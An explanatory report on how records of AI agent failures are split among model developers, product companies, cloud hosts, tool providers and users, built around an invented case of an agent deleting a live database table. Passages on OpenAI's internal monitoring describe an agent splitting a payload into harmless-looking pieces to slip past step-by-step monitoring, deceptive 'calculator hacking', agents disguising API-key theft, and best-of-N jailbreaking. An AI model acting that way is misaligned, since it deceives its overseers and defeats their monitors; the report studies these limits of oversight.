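# How evidence about AI agent failures is split among model developers, product companies and users

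## The parties behind an AI agent and the records each keeps

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task by choosing its own actions, such as running commands, editing files or querying a database, rather than following steps that a programmer fixed in advance. People use agents to write code, file expenses and book travel. Usually one organisation trains the model, another builds the program that lets it act, others run the services that the program calls, and the user sets the task and deals with the result. Each keeps some record of what happened, but none automatically receives the others' records. A failure can therefore be obvious to a shop whose website has stopped working but leave no sign in the records of the company that trained the model.

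*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as "split across parties". The service that an agent harms has the traffic and the source accounts, but these don't identify the model's vendor or the customer behind the agent. The vendor has detailed logs tied to customer accounts, but it can't efficiently use an outside report to find the right run among the many in progress at the time. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations connected.

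### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness, or scaffold, contains the instructions and guardrails the model works under. Tools are the services and applications the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can access there. Anthropic argues that an agent's behaviour depends on all four, and that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

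The scaffold is also the program that drives the agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force, the working directory and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model through an API, the interface by which one program uses another.
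3. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as run a command.
4. If a tool call comes back, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each Codex prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, so the last prompt of a run contains almost the entire history and is valuable evidence. But once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items.

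Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The customer's code runs most tools, and these account for the vast majority of tool traffic on Anthropic's platform. For these tools, Anthropic receives the schema (the tool's name, description and input format) and whatever result the scaffold sends back, but never the code behind the tool. Anthropic's own servers run a few other tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, so the company has a first-hand record of their execution.

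### An invented case: the deleted table

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' loyalty points in a database run by a database host. An engineer at the shop opens a coding agent made by another company and asks it to remove unused tables from the test database. The scaffold gives the model a tool described as "run one statement on the test database". The tool's code reads the database's address from a settings page, where a colleague of the engineer pasted the live database's address by mistake months earlier.

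The model requests a list of tables and the date of the newest row in each. One table has gained no rows for a year. The model then requests a DROP TABLE statement, which deletes a table, and the scaffold runs it. The database confirms the deletion, and the model returns a closing message that the test database is tidy. But the live shop still reads that table whenever a customer redeems old points, so redemptions fail the next morning.

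### What each party's records contain

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "developer" for anyone who helps build an AI system, including those who build the scaffold, and "deployer" for whoever runs the system and serves it to users. Tracing the evidence about a failure like the shop's requires more specific roles. The model developer trains the underlying model. The product company builds and runs the agent on top of it. A hosting provider, if there is one, runs the model on its own machines for the developer. Tool providers operate the services that the agent calls, and the user sets the task and receives the result.

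One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, OpenAI trains its own models and sells Codex, and a firm that writes its own scaffold is both product company and user. It is also common for a different party to fill each role, as in the shop's case. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) models an agent whose machines, model, tools and application code come from different parties, and notes that a single party rarely controls all of them.

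**The model developer** holds whatever crossed its API: the engineer's request, the product company's instructions, the tool description with the words "test database" in it, the model's full reasoning, the DROP TABLE statement, the confirmation and the closing message. If the developer can tell which requests belong together, it can reconstruct the run from start to finish, and the run will appear successful. The developer has no record of the failed redemptions or of the database's address, which the tool's code supplied after the model's output had left the API. Chocron and colleagues likewise say that a vendor observes model calls but not the agent's external actions, its tools, its execution environment or any processing on the operator's side. If the engineer returns to the same conversation and types a complaint, it becomes part of the next prompt and reaches the developer's systems,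 but a phone call to the product company does not.

**A hosting provider** changes who holds that log. Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can use models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS may keep prompts and outputs for some models, and its staff may review them where the developer makes human review a condition of access. AWS does not share this content with the developer. If the product company had bought its model this way, AWS might hold the record of the DROP TABLE statement, and the model developer would hold nothing. As the model's host, AWS would know no more about the wrong address than the developer did.

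Only **the product company's** ordinary records could contain the mistake itself, because its code joined the statement to the address. Whether they do depends on what the company chose to log. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, records each model request and tool execution and can export these records to the customer's own collector. The product company does not get the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI also keeps its models' reasoning text out of API responses.

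The product company also has less evidence when the harness runs outside its own systems. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) notes that the model often sits on a remote server while the harness runs in the user's own workspace. The fullest record is then created on the user's machine, and the product company has only what the program sends back.

**The tool provider**, here the database host, receives a DROP TABLE statement over a connection that uses the shop's own credentials, so it looks like any other statement from the shop. The host doesn't receive the prompt or the agent's reasoning, and for many tools this is deliberate. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, is that a tool's server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host may not record the statement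 either. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a setting that can log commands that create, alter or drop tables, but the default, according to the reference site postgresqlco.nf, is to log none. A host that never changed the default would have no logged statement to explain the missing table.

**The user** has the request, the closing message and whatever steps the product chose to display. The shop also sees the outcome directly, which nobody else in the chain does, though it may arrive late and without a known cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient at the end of the chain, who experiences the agent's action but had no part in producing it. The shop's customers are recipients, who see an error message and have no reason to suspect that an agent was involved. The paper concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of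 how the whole system works, and the example of the deleted table supports this.

The table below shows how the evidence is divided when a different organisation fills each role, the scaffold runs on the product company's servers, and the model is closed (its developer does not offer it for download). "Visible" means that the party encounters the item in readable form in the ordinary course of business, whether or not it stores a copy. Descriptions of settings or damage in a conversation count as prompts.

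| Party | Prompts | Raw chain of thought | Tool calls | Tool results | Scaffold code and settings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (through its own API) | Normally visible | Normally visible | Normally visible | Normally visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Hosting provider | Normally visible | Sometimes visible | Normally visible | Normally visible | Not visible | Not visible |
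| Product company | Normally visible | Not visible | Normally visible | Normally visible | Normally visible | Sometimes visible |
| Tool provider | Not visible | Not visible | Normally visible (own service only) | Normally visible (own service only) | Not visible | Sometimes visible |
| User | Sometimes visible | Not visible | Sometimes visible | Sometimes visible | Sometimes visible | Normally visible |

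The hosting provider's entry for raw reasoning is the least certain, because AWS describes its retention in terms of prompts and completions and does not mention reasoning separately. The raw reasoning column would differ for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, gives full access to its reasoning text.

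### Visibility, and an assumption from 2024

Chan and colleagues define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". The definition covers use in general. They wanted this information mainly so that governments and others could oversee agents and hold someone accountable for them. They distinguish visibility from explainability, which is whether people can understand why a system generated a particular output.

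In their proposals, they assume that the deployer can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default because it runs the agent, although it may choose not to collect or store them out of respect for users' privacy. Tool providers see only the part that concerns their own service. This was a fair description of the market the proposals addressed, in which the most capable models were available only through deployers. According to a footnote, those deployers also happened to be the developers.

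The assumption is much weaker when the model and the scaffold belong to different firms. Both firms are deployers in Chan and colleagues' sense, since one serves a model and the other serves an agent that contains it, but their inputs and outputs differ. The model developer sees the request to delete a table, while the product company also sees the address the deletion goes to. A tool result in the developer's log may also differ from what the tool returned, because the scaffold may shorten or rewrite material before passing it on. If the database attached a warning to its reply and the scaffold forwarded only the first line, the warning would be missing from both the model's prompt and the developer's log. Chan and colleagues foresaw part of this, noting that a user might combine systems from several deployers into one agent, and that each system alone might seem too minor to justify any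 monitoring.

### Holding, reading and understanding a record

A party that could have seen something may still have no record of it. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, can export a log of its activity to the customer's own systems, but according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it exports nothing until an administrator sets up a destination. Records can also be incomplete. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of how to audit agents that operate computers, archived the name of every tool call but kept results only for calls that read files. One model, Claude Sonnet 5, made 1,591 calls to other tools, and it is impossible to tell from the archive whether the system executed or refused any of them.

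A company may hold a record that it cannot read. Along with the summary or the empty field, Anthropic sends its customers an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they must pass back unchanged as the conversation continues. The product company in the shop's case could therefore have the model's full reasoning about the table on its own disks without being able to read it. OpenAI splits this record differently for customers with zero data retention, whose inputs and outputs it does not store. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps the decryption key and the customer keeps the encrypted text, so the reasoning becomes readable only when the customer sends it back.

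Understanding a run is even harder. The model developer can read all of the shop's run and not know that anything went wrong. The reasoning text may help less than it seems to, since Reed and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning has "no necessary connection with the truth". Suppose the model wrote that the table was safe to delete because it was in a test database. That claim would match the tool description, but it would be false. The developer cannot even ask whether the model should have checked, or whether the fault lies entirely with the person who pasted the address, until someone shows it the settings page.

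## What the model developer sees through its API and its own products

A model developer can read an agent's run from start to finish only if it can tell which requests belong to that run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how much people let agents do without supervision, shows how much this matters. It used evidence from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run agents they designed, and from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Both ran on Claude models, but Anthropic could answer quite different questions with the evidence from each.

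### Single actions on the API

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. It gave Claude each call along with the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and judged whether a person seemed to be supervising. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agents' calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

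All of these figures depend on Claude's judgements, which can be wrong. Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. It also notes that customers may review an agent's work later, in ways that aren't visible through the API. The upper bound covers only supervision that is visible in the prompt, so the true share could be above or below 73%. The figure for irreversible actions has a similar weakness. Claude would probably have rated the shop's DROP TABLE statement as harmless, because the tool description identified the database as a test database.

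Anthropic could not tell whether many of the actions were real. One group of calls, with an average autonomy score of 7.7, consisted of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit on their own. Anthropic cannot determine whether the trades Claude orders go through. In one of the riskiest groups, agents built ways to steal API keys and disguised them as ordinary software features. The company believes that many apparent data thefts are evaluations, in which someone stages an attack to see how the model behaves, but its classifications do not separate tests from production use. The scaffold supplies the tool results in either case, and a simulated exchange can return the same confirmation as a real one. The apparent severity of a log entry may therefore differ from the actual harm.

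Anthropic also has "no reliable way" to group API requests into sessions, so it analysed each call separately. Each sampled call included what came before it but not what followed. If the sample had included the shop's DROP TABLE statement, Anthropic would have had the engineer's request and the list of tables, but not the closing message or any later complaint.

This also limits what anyone can infer about whole tasks from the 0.8% figure. If irreversible calls occurred independently at that rate, about a third of runs with 50 calls would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). If they were concentrated in a few runs, the share would be far smaller. A sample of separate calls can't show which is closer to the truth. The sample also overrepresents agents that make many calls, since an agent that makes 200 calls per task is a hundred times as likely to appear in it as one that makes two.

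### Whole sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic writes the program that sends Claude Code's requests, so it can link them and follow a piece of work from beginning to end. This let it measure how long the agent worked before stopping and how often people interrupted it. The median stretch of work was around 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%.

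The interruptions are the most useful part of this data for studying failures, because when a user stops the agent and corrects it, the same record contains both the mistake and the complaint. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude classified the interruptions itself, but it used the surrounding session to do so, which the API sample lacked.

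Even a complete session record does not show the eventual outcome. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The company could check some of its classifications against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that its classifier labelled as creating or modifying code. Success was harder to establish. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the classifier judged that the person had achieved their aim and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation.

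Anthropic acknowledges that it could not observe real-world outcomes, including whether anyone used the code. If the shop's engineer had used Claude Code, thanked it for tidying the database and closed the window, the session might well have counted as a verified success. The study also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Failures there are the least likely to leave a complaint, because nobody is exchanging messages with the agent. People overwhelmingly use Claude Code for software, so its sessions show little about how an agent handles medical records or customer refunds.

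### Why requests are hard to link

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, divides a session into the user's requests and each request into steps. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls it produces. The API receives the steps one at a time, and nothing in the standard format links them.

*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from a model provider's side. It examines two clusters of machines that served a paid coding-agent plan at Bailian, Alibaba's model platform. The platform's API keeps no memory between requests, so each request repeats the one before it, as Codex's prompts do. The third request in the shop's run, for example, would contain all of the second, plus the DROP TABLE statement and the database's confirmation.

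This repetition makes it possible to rebuild the session. Wang and colleagues linked two requests if they came from the same user ID, the later one was exactly one turn further on, and its text began with the full text of the earlier one. They compared coded fingerprints of the text because their data contained no readable prompts. They then chained the linked pairs together. This works well for an orderly run like the shop's, but many runs are less orderly.

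A user ID may represent one person or a whole organisation. If a product company sends all its users' requests through one account, thousands of sessions open with the same instructions. If the product starts two attempts from an identical prompt, the next request could continue either one. A proxy, a service that forwards requests for others, can hide their source entirely.

Scaffolds also shorten conversation histories. When Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter list, the next prompt no longer begins with the previous one, so matching the two prompts fails. One run then looks like two in the log, with the second starting in the middle of a job. If the shortened history includes only the fact that the agent removed an unused table, the model's reasons for removing it appear only in the first run.

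Some agents divide their work among subagents, each with its own conversation with the model. Several subagents may start with the same history, so one session splits into branches. Others start with new instructions written by the main model. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when people use Claude Code to start further sessions, the model's messages may be indistinguishable from ones a person typed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had its own staff's transcripts. A developer with only API logs could easily mistake a subagent's work for a short request from somebody else.

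Long pauses can also prevent a developer from linking requests from the same conversation. In the Bailian data, about 90% of the reuse of earlier text came within roughly 100 seconds, so a developer could link most requests with little computation by searching only the last few minutes. But *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which analysed a day's traffic from three deployed agents, found that sessions spend far more time idle than working and that users can resume them after long pauses. The shop's redemptions fail the next morning, and if the engineer then returns to the old conversation to complain, a search of the last few minutes would not link the complaint, the only request that mentions the damage, to the earlier requests.

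Finally, one agent may use several companies' models. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from the code-hosting platform GitHub, which runs coding agents on its own machines. Nearly all the sessions came from one product, the Copilot cloud agent. Claude models ran 56.4% of the sessions and GPT models 17.5%, and the model was not recorded for 25.3%. The *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which examined 7,581 of Copilot's proposed code changes, found that software developers often assign the same issue to Copilot several times, so work on one problem can easily span several sessions. If Claude made a mistake in the first attempt and a GPT model fixed it in the second, neither model developer could link the mistake to its repair by matching text in its own logs.

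Wang and colleagues could rebuild sessions while Anthropic reports no reliable way to do so, probably because they needed the sessions for different purposes. The researchers reconstructed two hours of traffic after the fact, and they consider it typically impractical to infer sessions from stored requests while traffic is live. They wanted to assign work to machines efficiently, and a wrong link only slows that work slightly. In an investigation, a wrong link would attach one customer's action to another customer's run. Anthropic calls for industry-wide research on linking methods that preserve privacy. Shared identifiers would be more direct than matching text.

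### How summaries lose rare failures

Linked sessions would still contain far more text than a developer's staff could read, and much of it is private. Anthropic's answer is a tool that summarises usage without showing analysts the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced it, and the company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in four stages:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
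2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group, or cluster.
4. The system discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.

The minimum sizes protect customers whose activity would otherwise stand out, but they also remove unusual events that an investigator of failures might want. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for identifying rare but possibly very consequential patterns. In the autonomy study, the minimums applied to both tool calls and customers, so a task that only a few customers gave their agents could not appear in the results.

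An invented example shows how a developer can miss a failure. Suppose customers' agents make 500 million tool calls in a month, and in 6,000 of them the model deletes a table after checking only that it has no new rows, not whether any program still reads it. The developer samples one in every 500 calls, which would catch about 12 of these deletions. Its classifier describes about nine correctly and labels the others routine maintenance. The developer then discards any cluster with fewer than 50 calls, so the nine are dropped. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio's summaries might leak private information, gives 50 as an example of a minimum for chats.

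| Stage | Careless deletions remaining |
|---|---|
| All traffic for the month | 6,000 |
| Random sample of one million calls | About 12 |
| Correctly described by the classifier | About 9 |
| After the minimum of 50 calls per cluster | 0 |

The failure would have to happen about 33,000 times a month to fill a cluster of 50. Even then, a rule requiring a minimum number of customers per cluster would remove the cluster if most of the deletions came from one company's product.

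Anthropic sometimes merges small clusters instead of dropping them, but this would help little. If the nine deletions, each with a risk score of 9, joined 3,991 maintenance calls that each scored 2, the cluster's average would rise only from 2 to about 2.02.

The classifier can also cause the opposite error. If it mistook one ordinary call in every thousand for a careless deletion, the cluster would easily pass the minimum, with about 1,000 false entries and nine real ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes this danger as a practical one. If a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Cluster descriptions also tend to "assume the worst", so a correct answer without hedging may be described as "overconfidence". Anthropic strongly recommends against using such clusters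 to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

The tool's published accuracy figures are weak evidence that it can find agent failures. When Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. The main errors came in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Long agent runs are similar, and a summary could easily omit a single bad deletion among a hundred useful edits. The tests also concerned the topics of conversations, and Anthropic cautions that they did not validate judgements about the model's behaviour, which are needed to find failures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

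In a pilot, Anthropic gave three outside research groups aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations each, and asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, which would make rare failures even harder to find. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so outside researchers got no data from businesses that build their own agents on the API.

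In safety investigations, Anthropic does not apply the minimums, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts, including some on the API. It can therefore sometimes find a rare event. But the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe mainly concern abuse of the service, such as spam from networks of automated accounts. The shop's engineer broke no rule, and nothing in the run would have given an investigator a reason to open it.

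### What OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub can see

According to AI Productivity, a technology website, OpenAI runs broad searches of its own traffic for unexpected behaviour, then uses targeted monitors to estimate how often known problems occur. A broad search found "calculator hacking", a workaround that accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in deployment. This work relies heavily on the models' chain of thought, because a stated plan to cheat is easier to spot than a subtle bug in the finished code.

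A developer can discover a failure without an outside report if the failure is common and leaves signs in the text. The shop's deletion might leave none, because the model's mistake involved no deception.

Unlike Anthropic's API sample, the GitHub data let Richards and colleagues read each session step by step, including the results of tool calls, and connect it to the code change the agent proposed. The data include sessions that ended in errors, as well as changes that the project never accepted. They cover only public projects, though, and an accepted change may still break something later. The same paper describes a Microsoft study of 13.5 million Copilot conversations from production. The researchers published only aggregates, without prompts, tool inputs or the agent's output, so outsiders cannot use the study to trace a particular failure.

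GitHub counts each execution of the agent as a session, while many other studies call that a turn and use "session" for the whole conversation. Failure rates per session would therefore not be directly comparable between them.

### Agents used by the developer's own staff

A developer avoids many of these limits when its own employees are the users. It trains the model, writes the instructions, runs the scaffold and can speak to the person who set the task. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it uses its GPT-5.4 model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, the monitor reads the full conversation history in standard internal deployments, including the chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Human reviewers receive only the interactions that appear problematic. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local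 setups.

One case at OpenAI shows the advantage of controlling both a model and the system it runs in. An agent tried to hide material that might raise suspicion, and it assembled a payload in pieces so that each would seem harmless by itself. It later switched to an approach that respected its constraints. A monitor that judged each step separately could have missed the attempt, but OpenAI had the whole session. It also controlled the developer prompt, which contained the agent's instructions. OpenAI concluded that the prompt's wording had encouraged the behaviour and revised it, after which similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. On the public API, the prompt would have belonged to a customer. OpenAI might have been able to read it, but could not simply have rewritten it and observed the effect.

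Internal monitoring can also produce rates for categories of behaviour. The news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* lists circumventing restrictions, deception and concealed uncertainty as the most common problems, each affecting less than 1% of traffic. These rates depend on what the monitor recognises. The 0.1% figure counts only traffic the monitor does not read, so it excludes any misbehaviour the monitor reads but fails to detect.

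The rates may not apply to customers either. OpenAI's figures come from employees of an AI company who use its coding agents in an environment the company controls. If an engineer there finds a table missing, they can ask the team that built the agent, and that team can look up the database's address. The shop's engineer would have to start with the product company's support desk.

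## Data retention, cloud resale and open weights as limits on the developer's view

If the shop's complaint does get from the support desk to the model developer, the developer will need a log to check it against. It may have deleted the log by then, agreed never to keep one, or never received the traffic. Which of these applies depends mostly on which model the product company bought and from whom.

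### Ordinary API retention

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policy. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days is now the default minimum for its most capable models, while retention for its other models depends on the customer's agreement and settings.

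OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts, responses and the output of its safety classifiers. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features also need to store content. The Conversations feature keeps a conversation until the customer deletes it, so OpenAI may hold records from a product company that are much older than 30 days.

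Google logs less of the traffic to most of its Gemini models. Google Cloud may log a customer's prompts if a classifier detects suspicious activity, and keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. Nothing about the shop's run would look suspicious, so Google would probably have no abuse log of it if the agent had used Gemini through Google Cloud.

Even where a log exists, usually nobody reads it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags content as potentially harmful, and each access creates a record they cannot alter. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data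 Retention Policy* reports that content may be kept for up to two years if Anthropic's classifiers flag it as violating the usage policy. The rules therefore preserve evidence of suspected misuse longest. An ordinary malfunction like the shop's would not be flagged, so its log would be deleted after the usual 30 days.

Thirty days can easily be too short. Suppose the shop's customers rarely redeem old points, so the shop takes 14 days to notice the problem. The product company's support desk then takes 10 days to pass the complaint to an engineer, who spends a week ruling out a fault in the company's own code. The report reaches the developer on day 31, a day too late.

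### Zero data retention and the 2026 rule for the most capable models

OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it has approved. Under this arrangement, it stores no inputs or outputs except images that may show child sexual abuse. It can withdraw the arrangement from particular customers for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first tell the customer in writing, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

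Some records remain even when the content is not kept. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that when Google serves OpenAI's models under this arrangement, it still records token counts (a measure of text length) and response times. Records like these might confirm that the shop's run took place, but they would not show that the agent deleted a table.

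Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A system that discards each request after checking it can't compare the variations.

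Many customers objected. Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5, even as it sold the model to customers through GitHub Copilot and its Foundry platform, according to The Free Press Journal. On 19 August OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which it described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

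The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. The 30-day retention rule is still the default, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 in November. But eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications until the new system is ready. Some products built on Claude may offer their business customers the same option, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

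Both new systems keep content long enough to compare requests, but out of reach of the developer's staff. With Private Safety Processing, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, and software searches it for patterns across related requests. If the software finds one, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer can store the data in its own cloud account. Flags go to the customer's reviewers, and no Anthropic employee needs to see the content.

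For someone investigating a failure, this is better than ordinary zero data retention because a copy survives. But "the customer" in these contracts is whoever buys access to the model. In the shop's case that is the product company, which would decide whether the developer could see the log, and the shop might not know the log existed.

The automated searches also mainly target misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons. OpenAI does mention one kind of agent failure, in which a system keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Software could detect that failure from the conversation alone, unlike the shop's mistaken deletion.

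### Models bought through a cloud platform

When Fable 5 launched, customers who wanted to use it on Amazon Bedrock had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS.

AWS has since dropped this arrangement and now keeps Fable's prompts and outputs on its own systems for up to 30 days. The old setting still exists, but it no longer sends anything to a model developer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems analyse all retained Fable traffic and that AWS staff may review what a classifier flags. For Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, Bedrock stores nothing, whichever setting the customer chooses. If the shop's agent had used Opus 4.8 through Bedrock,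 neither Anthropic nor AWS would have a log of the DROP TABLE statement.

The rules on Google Cloud are less clear. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for the Fable and Mythos models and for OpenAI's flagship models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Its staff may assess prompts that classifiers flag. Google also says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Both statements could be true, because Google says that model providers also use automated tools to analyse the logs, and Anthropic's tools might do so without removing any data. Google's stated requirement may also be out of date, like the original setting on Bedrock. Google Cloud also sells a second version of Claude that Anthropic manages, so knowing that a product uses Claude on Google Cloud does not establish who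 has the log.

Anthropic runs the Claude models on Microsoft Foundry itself. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that some of them run on Microsoft's infrastructure, where Anthropic also stores any content its safety systems flag for it to review. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic should therefore be able to see about as much of this traffic as it sees through its own API. OpenAI does not have a similar view of how its models are used on Foundry, because Microsoft does not make customers' prompts or completions available to it.

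The table below compares the default arrangements. It leaves out customers' own logs and any special agreements.

| Model and seller | Who stores content | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, from Anthropic | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a safety flag |
| Fable, on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a safety flag |
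| Fable, on Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Google | Up to 30 days | Google staff, after a flag; Anthropic's access is unclear |
| Fable, on Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS staff, after a flag |
| OpenAI's closed models, on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| Opus 4.8, on Bedrock | Nobody | Not applicable | Nobody |

A developer could easily misread this evidence. If the same model made the same mistake for customers of Foundry and Bedrock, Anthropic might have logs of the failures on Foundry and none of those on Bedrock. The mistake would then seem to be a problem with Foundry.

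### Closed government networks

Retention terms matter much less when the model runs on a network with no connection to the developer. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described this situation in a March 2026 declaration in the company's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense. Ramasamy said that Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude, and could not change the model or switch it off once it was running on the military's systems.

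Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, because the government was claiming that the company might interfere with military operations. But the argument is plausible, since a network cut off from the developer can't send it logs. The government or its contractors may keep detailed records, but Anthropic would depend on officials to report an agent's failure on such a network, and secrecy rules might prevent them from sharing the prompt that a useful report would need.

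### Open weights

The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it, and whoever runs it decides what to log. Cloud companies that host these models often keep little data. Google Cloud turns off prompt logging for hosted open models by default. AWS keeps flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

A developer can still test copies of its model that other companies run. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight Kimi models, published K2 Vendor Verifier for this purpose in 2025. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other companies that host Kimi K2. It then checks whether each copy calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's version, and whether the calls follow the format that the tool requires.

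Some variation is normal because a model can give different answers to the same request. But all the hosts are supposed to run the same model, so a large difference suggests a problem with a host's software or settings. For example, the host may have compressed the model too heavily to save memory.

These tests need no customer data, so they avoid the conflict with privacy. They can show that a host's copy often produces malformed tool calls, which would affect many users. They can't detect a mistake that every copy makes, because they compare each copy with Moonshot's own version. They also can't reconstruct a particular run, so if Kimi had deleted the shop's table, Moonshot would still need the prompt from whoever kept it.

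### Who should qualify for zero data retention

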